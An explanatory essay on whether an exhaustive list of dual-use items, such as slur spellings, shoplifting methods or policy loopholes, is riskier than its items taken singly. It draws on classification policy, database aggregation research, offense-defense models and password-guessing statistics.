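# Requests for exhaustive lists, and whether a complete list is riskier than its items

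## What is a request for an exhaustive list, and why might it need separate thought?

An enumeration request is a request for all the members of a category, or as many as possible, instead of a few examples. People send AI models such requests in their ordinary work, and most are routine, such as a request for every public holiday in Portugal or every file in a program that calls a certain function. A few are for things somebody could misuse, such as the spellings of a slur or ways to steal from a shop. One item from such a list is often harmless to mention or easy to find, but it is less obvious that the same is true of the whole list.

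Designers of question-answering systems were classifying list requests long before chatbots. In the early 2000s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested such systems in TREC, its series of evaluations for search technology. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* distinguishes among factoid questions, which have one short answer; definition questions, such as "What is a golden parachute?"; and list questions, which ask for different instances of one kind of thing, such as the names of chewing gums.

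A request for one example is close to a factoid question, except that any correct member of the category will do. A request for an explanation is close to a definition question, because the asker wants to understand something and the answer can't be judged by counting items. That scheme had no place for step-by-step instructions, which tell a person how to do one thing, in order, with enough detail to carry it out. Instructions can be confused with lists because they are often numbered, but a recipe may fail if one step is removed, while removing one name from the list of chewing gums leaves the others just as good.

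Layout is a poor guide to whether someone asked for an exhaustive list, because models produce lists whether or not anyone asks for one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied preference models, which stand in for human judges when developers train or grade a language model. They rewrote answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature. When that feature was list-like structure, the preference models picked the structured version 89.5% of the time. In the training data they examined, human annotators favored structure too, choosing the structured answer in 65.5% of the cases where only one of the two had structure. So a model may answer a question about the benefits of exercise in bullet points even if the person didn't want every known benefit.

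It also matters whether the asker wants some of the items or all of them. In 2001, NIST's *List Task* asked for a fixed number, such as nine novels by John Updike, and a system could answer with the nine most famous. By 2004 the correct answer was every distinct instance in the document collection. NIST's assessors had to look at the whole set of answers, because a single answer doesn't show whether it repeats another or how much is missing. Voorhees nevertheless describes a list question as "shorthand for asking the same factoid question multiple times". If it were only that, a request for an exhaustive list would raise no issue that its items don't already raise, and a model that would name any one member might as well name them all.

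### Breadth, depth and coverage

Breadth is how many items a list contains. Depth is how much usable detail it gives about each item. Coverage is the share of all existing items in the category that the list contains. TREC measured coverage as instance recall, which is the number of correct, distinct answers a system returned divided by the number of known instances. A system that names 12 of an author's 15 books has a coverage of 80%. If it adds five titles the author never wrote, breadth rises to 17 but coverage stays at 80%.

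It is hard to establish the total against which a list's completeness is measured. For TREC, the total included only the answers that the assessors and competing systems had found, an average of 8.8 per question and never more than 41. Book titles at least stay the same, but people can invent new spellings of a slur at any time, so "every variant" can only mean every variant that somebody has noticed so far.

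The table uses invented numbers to show how far the three measures can come apart.

| List | Breadth | Depth | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 known shoplifting methods, a few words on each | 45 items | Low | 90% |
| 2 of the same 50 methods, a full page on each | 2 items | High | 4% |
| 45 of 900 recorded spellings of a slur | 45 items | Low | 5% |
| All 3 gaps in a short refund policy, a full page on each | 3 items | High | 100% |

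A list's length doesn't show whether it is complete, since a list of three can include everything that belongs on it. Training may push models to cover more points in less depth. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for a bias they call vagueness, a preference for many unspecific claims over a few specific ones. Reward models, which score answers during training, disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the answer pairs used in that test.

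### Three requests, each with two possible senders

A forum moderator asks a model for every spelling variant of a slur so that a filter can block them. A user the moderator banned could send the same request, hoping to find a spelling the filter misses.

Suppose a shop owner asks for every shoplifting method to watch for. Someone planning to steal from shops could send the same request, since anyone can add the words "to watch for". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, contains a nearly identical example and approves a list of common methods without detailed instructions. However, the owner in that example asks only for popular methods, not all of them. The example's wording dates from October 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later updates but mention no change to it.

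A compliance officer might ask for every loophole in a company's refund policy in order to close them. The same request might come from a fraudster who lives off false returns, or from an ordinary customer who wants some money back without breaking any rules, so "bad intent" is a matter of degree here. People also look for tax loopholes either to use them or to close them. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, a 2025 paper, presents a prototype that could in principle serve both people of limited means who want to plan their taxes and public institutions that want to know where the gaps are.

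These categories differ in how much an item's name reveals. Once a spelling is written down, there is no further detail to hold back. Knowing the name of a shoplifting method doesn't give someone the skill to use it. Loopholes probably fall in between, since a reader who knows which clause is weak can often work out the rest. A rule that permits names and forbids instructions therefore reduces the risk of the shop owner's request a fair amount, but barely reduces the risk of the moderator's.

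### Dual use, marginal risk and information hazards

Information is dual-use when it is useful both for protection and for harm. All three lists are dual-use, as is much of what people need to know. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of a question about common tactics among people who prey on children, which could come from a predator or a worried parent. Calling information dual-use doesn't settle whether its protective value outweighs its potential for harm.

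The marginal risk of an answer is how much more likely it makes harm, given what the asker could already find or do. The term entered the AI debate largely through arguments over open models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of such models as the added risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. They surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including scams and cyberattacks, and found that in most cases past studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers center their reasoning on the same comparison.

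Both works compare whole technologies. Applying the comparison to a single answer requires specifying what the asker could already get. If a trade magazine has published a thorough list of shoplifting methods, a model that writes a similar one adds little. If the methods are scattered over a hundred public pages, the model saves the asker the work of collecting them. Kapoor and colleagues note that marginal risk also changes as models and society's defenses change. If a freely downloadable model can write the list, anyone able to run that model can already get it.

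True facts may carry risk even when they are public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) gave this idea its usual name. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The restriction to true information matters for lists that a model writes, because the model may invent some items, and an invented loophole falls outside the definition.

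Several of Bostrom's subtypes of information hazard apply to lists. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a weapon, and an idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed specifications. Adding detail to a list's items mostly adds data, while adding more items mostly adds ideas. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which pointing to a potent idea raises risk even though the idea is already in print. He reasons that an adversary faces "a vast search task" because there are countless ways to do harm, and that anyone who singles out the most promising ones shortens the search.

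That argument is often a good reason for discretion, but it fits exhaustive lists less well than it might seem to. In Bostrom's account, selection shortens the search. Someone who reads 45 unranked shoplifting methods still has to choose among them, whereas a short answer naming the two that work best has already made the choice. On this reasoning, a ranked handful could be worse than the full set. But the full set can also help the reader, since it may include a method they would never have thought to look for.

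Bostrom's paper catalogs hazards without estimating how common or serious they are. In the closing discussion, he argues that in many cases the best response is to proceed as though no hazard existed, because ignorance is also dangerous. Clumsy suppression can backfire too. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

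### What changes when a model writes the list

People compiled lists of slurs, thefts and loopholes long before language models existed, but the work took time and usually required some knowledge of where to look. A model produces a plausible list in seconds for someone without that time or knowledge. The list may be incomplete, however. According to *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), a model that writes freely has no principled criterion for telling whether it has finished.

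The model also has very little information about who is asking. A police officer who advises shops on theft can see the shop, and a colleague in the legal department knows whether the person asking about refund loopholes works in compliance. A model has only the text of the request, perhaps with a stated reason, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude typically cannot verify such reasons. The banned forum user, for example, can easily claim to be a moderator. Anthropic still gives stated reasons some weight, because they can make an innocent reading more likely and shift part of the blame onto a person who lied.

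Many people send Claude the same message, so it is in effect answering all of them. Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different users send one message, and describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices". Anthropic concludes that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most senders mean ill, because the possible harm is low or the benefit to everyone else is high.

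A little algebra shows how both can be right. Suppose that a share *p* of the senders are malicious. Let *b* be the average benefit of answering each of the other senders, and *h* the average marginal harm of answering each malicious one. Answering does more good than harm when (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *ph*, or equivalently when *p* is below *b*/(*b* + *h*). If the harm from one misuse is 99 times the benefit of one honest use, the model should decline once more than 1% of senders are malicious. If the harm is a quarter of the benefit, it can answer until malicious senders pass 80%. Any figures for the moderator, the shop owner or the compliance officer would be guesswork, but the formula shows that a longer list would have to change *p*, *b* or *h* to change the decision.

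Going from one example to the full set raises *b* and probably raises *h*. If both grow in the same proportion, the threshold does not change and the full list should be treated like the example, which fits the view of a list as repeated single questions. If the harm grows faster, a model could be right to give the example but not the list. If the benefit grows faster, as it might for a moderator whose filter is of little use until it catches most variants, the complete list would be easier to justify than part of it. The mix of senders may also change, since the people who want every item are not necessarily the people who want one. A request for a complete list therefore raises the question of whether the list carries a risk that its items do not carry singly, and whether any such risk is larger than the extra good the list does. The answer may differ for slurs, shoplifting and refunds.

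## Can a collection be dangerous when every item in it is harmless?

Long before chatbots existed, government officials had to decide whether to classify documents in which no single fact needed protection. The answer depends on whether aggregation risk exists, meaning risk that a collection carries beyond the risks of its individual items.

US practice on this was inconsistent. Arvin Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, quotes a 1950 letter from the Atomic Energy Commission to a contractor. It called for Top Secret protection of files marked Secret or lower if someone could combine them to work out Top Secret information. But a 1958 bulletin from the commission said, "A compilation of unclassified information is unclassified." Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, agreed with the bulletin. Anyone who thinks a list is no worse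 than its items needs an argument like Quist's, so each of its premises is worth examining.

### Quist's argument

Quist defines a compilation as an orderly arrangement of existing material from many sources in one document. The argument covers only compilations to which the compiler adds no information. Quist's examples include a map of land ownership drawn from public records, a table of road distances between cities and an alphabetical directory of residents, all of which a clerk could produce without knowing the subject.

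A technical handbook or scientific review differs from a mere compilation because an expert has picked out the reliable facts or commented on them. Quist would classify such a work if the expert's addition is secret, either by itself or in connection with the rest. Quist argues that secrecy is never justified for mere compilations, and gives three main reasons.

One objection to classifying a list of unprotected facts is that anyone, including an adversary, can collect the same facts and make the same list. Classifying it then costs money and protects nothing. It also makes the whole secrecy system less credible, because staff can see that they are being asked to protect something that can't be protected.

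Quist also argues from arithmetic that releasing a collection of unclassified items does no damage. Under the rules of the time, information could be classified only if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Releasing an unclassified item therefore does zero damage by definition, and any number of zeros adds up to zero.

The last reason is what Quist calls the keystone principle. The Department of Energy's classification guides forbid dividing a secret into parts that are all unclassified. Quist compares the secret to a photograph cut into puzzle pieces. If the picture is secret, officials must keep at least one key piece secret, so that nobody can rebuild the picture from the others. So if every piece was correctly left unclassified, the assembled picture can't be secret. When a compilation does seem to reveal a secret, Quist concludes that someone mistakenly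 left at least one of the items unclassified.

Quist later reworked the report as a book chapter, also called *Classification of Compilations of Information*, and drew on commercial law there for support. A combination of common workshop practices is not a trade secret unless the combination itself is unique. Copyright covers a compiler's selection or arrangement of facts, but not the facts. The copyright comparison is weaker support than it seems, because Quist also notes that systematic arrangement can be enough to make a compilation original, and arranging facts is all that Quist's clerk does.

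### How well the premises hold

The premise about adversaries is right if the adversary is able and determined. Quist wants officials to assume that anyone who receives a fact is highly qualified in the field and knows everything already released about it. That is a sensible assumption about a foreign intelligence service, but not about most people who might ask a model for shoplifting methods, because someone who could in principle collect 45 methods may never get around to it. Quist decided that the labor of compiling could not justify secrecy by itself.

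The premise also depends on the items already existing somewhere. Road distances and most spellings of a slur do. A shop's refund policy is public, but perhaps nobody has written down the gaps in it. A model that reads the policy and finds three gaps has done analysis, so Quist's rule for mere compilations would not cover the result.

The arithmetic is correct, but the zero comes from a legal definition, which gives the same label to items that would do a tiny amount of harm if released and items that would do none. In ordinary speech, too, "harmless" often means "not harmful enough to bother about." For example, one spelling of a slur might let one insult past one filter.

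Quist accepts that small harms add up when the items are already classified. If releasing a Confidential item does damage of 1, a Secret item 100 and a Top Secret item 10,000, then a hundred different Confidential items do as much damage as one Secret item, and a document containing all of them should be Secret. Quist thinks this rule is sound in theory but probably too awkward to use. An employee cleared only for Confidential material could read one report with 60 such items and another with 50 others, and would then hold Secret information without the clearance for it. The argument for leaving compilations open works only if each item does no harm at all.

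In a footnote, Quist concedes that the zero argument may fail if officials have to weigh risks against benefits. The risks of several items may be independent and add up in full, while the benefits may be partly the same benefit, which should count only once. (The footnote speaks of the risks and benefits "of classification", but it works as an exception only if they are those of release.)

Suppose a list has 30 items, each of which does 0.05 units of harm, and releasing any one of them brings the same 1 unit of benefit as releasing them all. A trainer who wants to show new moderators that people disguise slurs might be in this position, since one example makes the point. Each item passes when judged alone because its benefit exceeds its harm, but all 30 together do 1.5 units of harm for 1 unit of benefit. The total harm exceeds the benefit from the twenty-first item on. Someone who approved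 all 30 separately would have counted the same benefit 30 times.

The result is sensitive to how much the benefits overlap. If each item after the first adds just 0.02 of new benefit, the 30 items have a total benefit of 1.58, which outweighs the harm. Harms can overlap too. In Quist's example, 100 codes all open the same computer, so losing every code is not much worse than losing one. A thief who needs only one working method is closer to this case than to the 30 independent items, so the harm of each further item needs its own estimate.

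Even in the bad case, the 30 items do harm of 1.5 whether they are given in one list or in 30 separate answers. The footnote is therefore a good reason to judge a collection as a whole, but it doesn't describe a list more dangerous than the sum of its items. Such a list would have to contain something that none of its items contains.

The keystone principle doesn't rule this out, because it only instructs officials about labeling. A secret need not have any part that is secret by itself. Quist quotes a 1959 bulletin from the Atomic Energy Commission about production and shipping records. Each record covers so little material, or so short a time, that it reveals almost nothing, but enough of them together reveal a significant total. The commission chose to classify enough of the records that nobody could collect enough of the rest to work out the total. This satisfies the keystone principle,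 but it requires officials to withhold some records that are no more revealing than the ones they release.

A model could follow the same policy by always refusing to discuss an arbitrary few of the known spellings or methods, so that nobody could collect the full set from it. It would then refuse a moderator who asked about one of those spellings, for reasons unrelated to the spelling itself.

Quist's wording of the principle counts "contextual information" among the parts of a secret. This protects the principle from counterexamples but makes it somewhat less informative. If a list's completeness counts as one of its parts, then anything that appears only in the whole becomes a part by definition.

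The Department of Energy now has a rule that conflicts with Quist's. Its regulation on nuclear secrets, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), treats compilation separately from association, as Quist does, but says that a large number of similar unclassified pieces of information may merit classification if their "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value. Selection can be the expert judgment that Quist already allowed for, but a clerk can arrange the items and make the list complete.

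### Data association and cardinal aggregation

Database designers had to be more precise than this because they needed rules that a computer could enforce. *NCSC Technical Report 005* (1996), a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, distinguishes two situations that are both called aggregation.

In data association, two facts are public but the link between them is sensitive. A company may make its employees' names and its salary figures public but keep private who earns what. Everyone may know which firms and government agencies exist, while which firm works for which agency is secret. Ashby and colleagues consider this problem solved. The database designer puts the links in a separate table and restricts access to that table alone. The link is itself a fact, so it can serve as Quist's keystone.

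Sometimes a sensitive combination has more than two parts. Ashby and colleagues describe T. Y. Lin's method for choosing which parts to protect. Suppose that four combinations of facts are sensitive: A, B and C; A, C and F; D, F, Y and Z; and E, F, G and H. Withholding A and F leaves all four combinations incomplete, and so does withholding C and F. The owner of the data can choose whichever pair is less trouble to withhold, so A needn't be any more secret than C to be the one protected.

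Checking facts one at a time misses such combinations. *Inference and Cover Stories*, an article in a US National Security Agency journal, makes this point about the stories that hide the real purpose of an agent or project. It states that an attacker may be able to infer classified facts from such a story even if every fact in it is unclassified.

In the other situation, cardinal aggregation, single records of one kind are open, but a large number of them together is restricted. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's phone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. Ashby and colleagues argue that the agency should decide what it is trying to hide before it writes the rule. It could be the size of the staff, the strength of each department, or the names of people with special skills.

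The US Army's list of its own organizations raises the same difficulty. The full list is classified, but information about each organization is unclassified, even if its mission is secret. If the Army wants to hide its fighting strength, a list of only the combat units would give it away, but someone might also be able to estimate it from the communications units. Ashby and colleagues found it hard to get anyone to say how many organizations an unclassified list could include.

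Their clearest case is a communications network. News that one circuit is down isn't sensitive, and treating it as sensitive would make repairs impractical. But an adversary who knows about every outage may be able to see that the network temporarily depends on a single point, and attack it there. Knowing about only one or two outages would not be enough to plan an effective attack.

Some researchers consider cardinal rules fundamentally unsound, and Ashby and colleagues cite a 1991 position paper by Catherine Meadows for this view. They themselves describe the rules as a trade-off between protecting information and getting work done, and acknowledge that people with access to single records may be able to assemble the restricted set. Quist assumes the same about adversaries, and it is a serious objection to the rules. But the network is still easier to attack when someone knows all its outages,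 whether or not a rule can stop them from finding out.

### Four things a list can hold that its items do not

These cases suggest four things that can appear in a list without appearing in any of its items.

The first is the links between items, as with the names and salaries. The network outages are another example, because the weak point depends on how the broken circuits relate to each other.

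Second, a list can reveal a total. The phone book shows how many people the agency employs, and the shipping records show how much material a plant produces. A reader can count the entries without understanding them.

A reader can also learn from a list that nothing is missing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in guidance that Quist quotes, said that compilations are generally unclassified, but that the fact that the information "is complete for its intended purposes" may be classified. Someone who counts 500 entries knows that there are at least 500, but can't conclude that there are no more unless the list is marked as complete or comes from someone who would know.

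Finally, a list can reflect an expert's selection or ranking. A reader can learn something about which Army units matter from a list of only its combat units, but not from any single entry.

Quist would accept links and expert selection as reasons for secrecy, since the argument excludes both from the start. The dispute is about totals and completeness. The table applies all four factors to the earlier examples of a moderator, a shop owner and a compliance officer, any of whom might be less well-meaning than they appear.

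| What the list might add | Spellings of a slur | Shoplifting methods | Gaps in a refund policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | Which spellings get past which filter | Which methods suit which kind of shop | Which gaps pay off only when used together |
| A total | Roughly how much work the filter needs | Very little | How poorly drafted the policy is |
| Nothing is missing | Unattainable, since people keep inventing spellings | The owner can stop looking for more | The officer can stop looking for more |
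| Selection or ranking | The spellings that filters miss most often | The methods that staff notice least | The gap that is worth the most money |

The totals are nearly harmless in all three examples. An intelligence agency has reason to hide how many people it employs, but the number of known shoplifting methods seems to be of little use to anyone.

In each column, selecting and ranking the items seems to add the most harm, and as Bostrom's argument about attention suggested, neither requires a long list. A model that refused only long lists could still recommend one method to a thief who wants only one, which would be more useful to the thief than a long list.

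Making a list complete mostly helps defenders. Thieves and fraudsters need only one method or gap, so they gain little from knowing the list is complete. Shop owners and compliance officers gain a lot, because a single omission can cost them money.

There are two exceptions. The first is that some attackers need every item, as with the network outages. The second is a list of what the defender checks. A banned user who has the full list of spellings that a filter blocks knows that any other spelling will get through. That list is different from a list of all the spellings in use, although the two may share many items.

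A model also often has no count to check its list against, unlike the Army, which knows how many organizations it has. A model's statement that a list is complete therefore adds little to the items themselves.

A list of gaps in the refund policy is the best example of a list that is more harmful than its items taken separately. Suppose one gap concerns deadlines, another concerns proof of purchase, and each alone would cost the shop very little. A reader who sees both on one page may notice a way to exploit both with a single purchase. Spellings of a slur don't combine this way, since each is a substitute for the others. Shoplifting methods might, but a list that gives only a few words to each method would not show how.

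### Where to draw the line

A reviewer can check whether a collection contains links or rankings. Rules based on quantity have the further problem that somebody has to choose the quantity. Quist's chapter gives an example from a 1982 article by E. Smith. If the location of one US missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified, what is the classification of 23 locations, or of 499?

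Quist found the same problem in real guidance about equipment for secure communications. Individual inventory reports were unclassified, but a report with a "substantially complete" listing for a facility was classified. Quist asks whether that means 75% of the total, or 85%, 95% or 99%, and argues that nobody can apply such a rule consistently. The staff who used the guide also had no authority to choose a percentage, because that would be a new decision about what was secret and they could only apply existing ones.

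These objections show that the rule is hard to apply, but they don't show that it is useless. The word "substantially" is vague because, if the rule covered only complete lists, anyone could avoid it by leaving out one item. Likewise, a model told never to give an exhaustive list could give 44 of 45 shoplifting methods without breaking that instruction.

An organization can also set a number of items above which a collection is classified. *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (Burns, 1993) includes Teresa Lunt's summary of a 1991 workshop where Victoria Ashby reported on her study of military classification guides. In some Army systems, more than five records together were secret, while fewer were unclassified. This rule is consistent and easy to check, although the sixth record is presumably no more revealing than the fifth. Some participants objected that the Army was really protecting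 the inferences someone could draw from the records, rather than the set itself, and the rule didn't identify those inferences.

In *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) accept that releasing a small part of a database may be safe when releasing a large part is not. They argue that it should be possible to specify the secrets that need protection from too much disclosure. Naming the secret makes a threshold less arbitrary, because there is then at least something to calculate.

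Suppose, in the silo example, that the government wants at least 50 missiles to survive a surprise attack, and that the attacker will destroy every silo it can locate. The government could then safely reveal up to 450 of the 500 locations. A list of 23 would be safe, and a list of 499 would be almost as bad as the full set. A cautious official would set the limit well below 450, since the attacker may have found some silos without help. People could still disagree about the exact limit, but they would have a basis for deciding it. If the secret were the number of silos, a limit on locations would be the wrong rule, and the government should avoid confirming that any list is complete.

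Under the keystone principle, keeping 50 particular locations secret from everyone could give the same protection. A limit on quantity leaves each location available to anyone with a reason to ask, but someone has to make sure that the same people don't collect too many of them. Ashby and colleagues describe a crude way to do this. If there are 1,000 records and more than 300 together are sensitive, the designer can split them into ten blocks of 100 and give each user access to three. However, a user with a legitimate need for a record in a fourth block can't get it.

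The regulation in the eCFR addresses Quist's procedural objection by limiting who makes the decision. A trained classifier may classify a compilation if a topic in an official guide covers it. If no topic does, the director of the department's Office of Classification decides for most nuclear secrets. The standard of "sufficient value" is still vague, but fewer people have to interpret it.

It also matters whether a model's limit on lists is a percentage or a count. A model can apply a percentage only if it knows the total. There are 500 silos, but nobody knows how many spellings of a slur exist, so a model couldn't apply a rule against listing more than 80% of them. It can always apply a count, but a count ignores how much of the total a list covers. A limit of five items would stop a moderator's request for slur spellings almost at once, but would allow a complete list of the gaps in a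 refund policy that has only three.

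## How much does each further item add, and for whom?

Suppose there are 50 ways to steal from a shop. Each works on any given shop with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and a thief needs only one success. The chance that *k* methods all fail is 0.9^*k*, so a thief who tries *k* methods succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is 10% for one method, 65% for ten and 99.5% for all 50. The tenth method adds 3.9 percentage points, and the fiftieth adds 0.06.

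Unlike the thief, the shop owner gains least from the first methods and most from the last. If the owner closes *m* of the methods, a thief who knows all 50 still succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^(50 − *m*). Closing the first ten lowers the thief's chance by only one percentage point, while closing the last ten lowers it by 65.

| Number of methods | Chance of a thief who knows this many, if the owner has closed none | Chance of a thief who knows all 50, if the owner has closed this many |
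|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 65% | 98.5% |
| 25 | 93% | 93% |
| 40 | 98.5% | 65% |
| 49 | 99.4% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0% |

If a model listed 40 methods and held back ten, the thief's chance of success would fall by one percentage point. But if the owner closed all 40, a thief who knew the other ten would still have a 65% chance. A complete list can therefore be worth much more to the defender than to the attacker, but only if the owner acts on all of it. An owner who reads all 50 methods and closes the ten easiest gains almost nothing, because a thief with the same list is still nearly certain to succeed.

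### When only the tail still works

The thief in the first column of figures faces a shop with no defenses. Suppose instead that shops protected themselves against the 40 best-known methods long ago. Those methods would not help the thief, whether he learned one or all 40, but the ten methods in the tail would raise his chance of success from 0 to 65%. A model could then safely list the 40 best-known methods, and all of the marginal risk would come from the other ten.

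The owner needs the same ten methods, because blocking them brings the thief's chance back to 0. Whether listing them is good depends on who would have found them anyway and whether the owner acts before the thief does.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) analyzes what happens when an attacker and a defender are both searching. Its example is software flaws, which the attacker can use only if the defender hasn't found them. If there are *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them at random while the defender independently finds *D*, the attacker finds an average of *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* flaws that the defender missed. With 50 flaws, that average is 8 when each side finds 10, 12.5 when each finds 25, 8 again when each finds 40, and 0 when each finds all 50.

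Better searching therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the early effect gap exploitation, because the attacker exploits flaws the defender hasn't found, and the later one defensive saturation. The model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. This is roughly true of a refund policy between revisions but not of slur spellings, so a moderator may never reach the point where better searching favors the defender.

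Early on, the attacker can have a large advantage. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives the example of an operating system with a million bugs. In a year, a part-time attacker finds one bug and a defender with vast resources finds 100,000, so the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is only 10%. (Anderson's own figures for testing time imply that the defender finds 10,000 bugs, which lowers the chance to 1%.) In general, if an attacker knows one random item, the chance that the defender has closed it equals the share of all items the defender has closed. Even if the defender has closed 80% of a large set, an attacker who knows ten random items has about an 89% chance of knowing at least one that is still open.

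Those calculations treat the two searches as independent. If the thief and the owner ask the same AI model the same question, they will probably get many of the same items, so an owner who closes everything on their own list will also close most of what is on the thief's. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that such overlap favors the defender. In the 2026 essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin likewise expects attackers and defenders who review the same code with the same model to find similar flaws.

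Chauvin argues that AI is moving the search for software flaws from sparse to dense. In a sparse search, each side samples a small part of the code, so their finds rarely overlap and attackers benefit. Chauvin estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, together with earlier models and tools, probably found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. This is one person's estimate of a total that nobody knows. If it is right, defenders are well past the halfway point in that code. In the shop example, though, closing 80% of the methods still left a 65% chance for a thief who knew the rest.

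Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* charts the results of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's model searched software already in use. The chart starts at 23,019 findings and ends at 88 published advisories, with 1,006 flaws not yet patched. Chauvin expects defenders to benefit in the long run but warns of a dangerous period in 2026 and 2027, because many users install patches late or never. Similarly, a shop owner with a small budget may not be able to guard against all 50 methods on a list.

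### Changing the assumptions

The 50-method model assumes that the methods are separate and equally good, and that trying one takes no resources. Each assumption affects how much the last items on the list add.

One defense may stop many items at once. Anderson mentions that if half of the security-critical bugs in a system were of one type, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into software) might remove them all. Suppose the 50 shoplifting methods fall into five groups of ten, and one measure stops all ten methods in a group. The owner then needs only one method from each group, so five well-chosen examples could be as useful as the whole list. The same may be true for moderators if one filter rule catches hundreds of spellings.

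If the methods in a group also succeed or fail together on any given shop, the thief's 50 methods are equivalent to only five independent ones. The chance of success with all of them is then 41% instead of 99.5%. The owner's gains also become much more even, with the first measure lowering the thief's chance by 7 points and the fifth by 10. Finishing the list brought a large reward in the original model because that model treated every method as an independent threat.

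Trying a method may also be dangerous for the attacker. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) repeats a familiar argument in computer security, that attackers need only one working path while defenders must cover them all. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects that this ignores costs, and argues that defenders are winning as long as finding a flaw and exploiting it undetected costs more than the protected assets are worth. Monitoring can even reverse the argument, because one mistake may reveal the attacker.

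Suppose instead that each failed attempt carries a 20% chance that staff catch the thief, which ends the attempts. The chance of success is still 10% with one method, but 34% with ten and only 36% with all 50. The last 40 methods, which added 34 points when failure had no consequences, now add about one. In computer security, *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) notes that defenders can lock accounts or slow down transfers, and that attackers often work slowly to avoid triggering alerts. The original model fits a banned forum user who risks nothing by having a post blocked better than it fits a shoplifter.

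When attempts are limited, the order of the list matters more than its length. Suppose five of the 50 methods work half the time and the other 45 work about 5.6% of the time, which keeps the average at 10%. A thief who dares only two attempts succeeds 75% of the time using two of the best methods, but 19% of the time using two picked at random from the full list.

A ready list also saves time, especially on the last items. Suppose each hour of searching turns up one of the 50 methods at random, often one the searcher already has. Finding ten different methods takes about 11 hours on average, so a thief who needs only ten saves that much by asking a model. An owner who needs all 50 saves about 225 hours, including 50 for the last method alone. But if shops have already blocked 40 of the methods, a thief would need about 146 hours to find the ten that still work, and more if rare methods turn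 up less often than common ones. Many thieves would give up before then, so a list that includes those ten could make a real difference to them.

The number of targets matters as much as the number of methods. A thief who tries one method on 50 shops has the same 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once as a thief who tries 50 methods on one shop. Long lists are therefore mainly useful to attackers who care about a particular target. Someone who will steal from any shop, or insult people on any forum, may need only one example.

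### Diminishing returns in password guessing

Passwords are a rare case in which researchers have measured how much each further item on a list helps an attacker. An attacker guesses the most common password first, then the second most common, and so on. The guessing curve shows the share of accounts that a given number of guesses would open.

In 2011, with Yahoo!'s cooperation, Joseph Bonneau collected data on 69.3 million of its users over 48 hours. The software scrambled each password with a secret key, which Bonneau destroyed before the analysis, so the data showed how many people shared a password but not what it was. Bonneau's *The science of guessing* (2012) reports that the most common password would open 1.08% of accounts. *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* (Blocki and Liu, 2021) calculates upper and lower bounds for the same population and for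 seven other sets of passwords, several of them leaked from websites.

| Guesses per account, most common first | Share of Yahoo! accounts opened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08% | Bonneau, observed |
| 10 | About 2% | Converted from Bonneau's figures |
| 1,000 | 7–8% | Bonneau, for male and female users separately |
| 55,000 | 25% | Converted from Bonneau's figures |
| 262,144 | 34–36% | Blocki and Liu, bounds |
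| 2.1 million | 50% | Converted from Bonneau's fitted model |
| 67 million | 62–78% | Blocki and Liu, bounds |
| 106 million | 75% | Converted from Bonneau's fitted model |

The first quarter of the accounts takes about 55,000 guesses, the second about 2 million more, and the third more than 100 million. The figures for half and three-quarters of the accounts are less certain than the others because Bonneau had to fit a statistical model to estimate how common the rare passwords were, but they are consistent with Blocki and Liu's bounds.

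The curve flattens for a different reason than in the shop example. There, every method was equally good, and later ones added little because an earlier one had probably worked already. An account has only one password, so two different guesses can't both work on it. Later guesses add little because fewer people use those passwords. If an attacker guessed in random order, the average gain per guess wouldn't fall. A list of real shoplifting methods would probably show both effects, since some methods work better than others and several may work on the same shop.

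In Bonneau's data on 69.3 million users, 42.5% had a password that nobody else in the sample had. A list of every password shared by at least two users would have included none of those unique passwords.

How much of the list an attacker can use depends on how many guesses the system allows. Using passwords from the gaming site Neopets, Blocki and Liu estimated that lowering the limit on wrong guesses from 128 to 64 would protect only about 0.5% of accounts. An attacker who has stolen a site's file of scrambled passwords faces no such limit. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* says that such attackers can test many billions of guesses per second, so even the last entries on a long list are useful to them.

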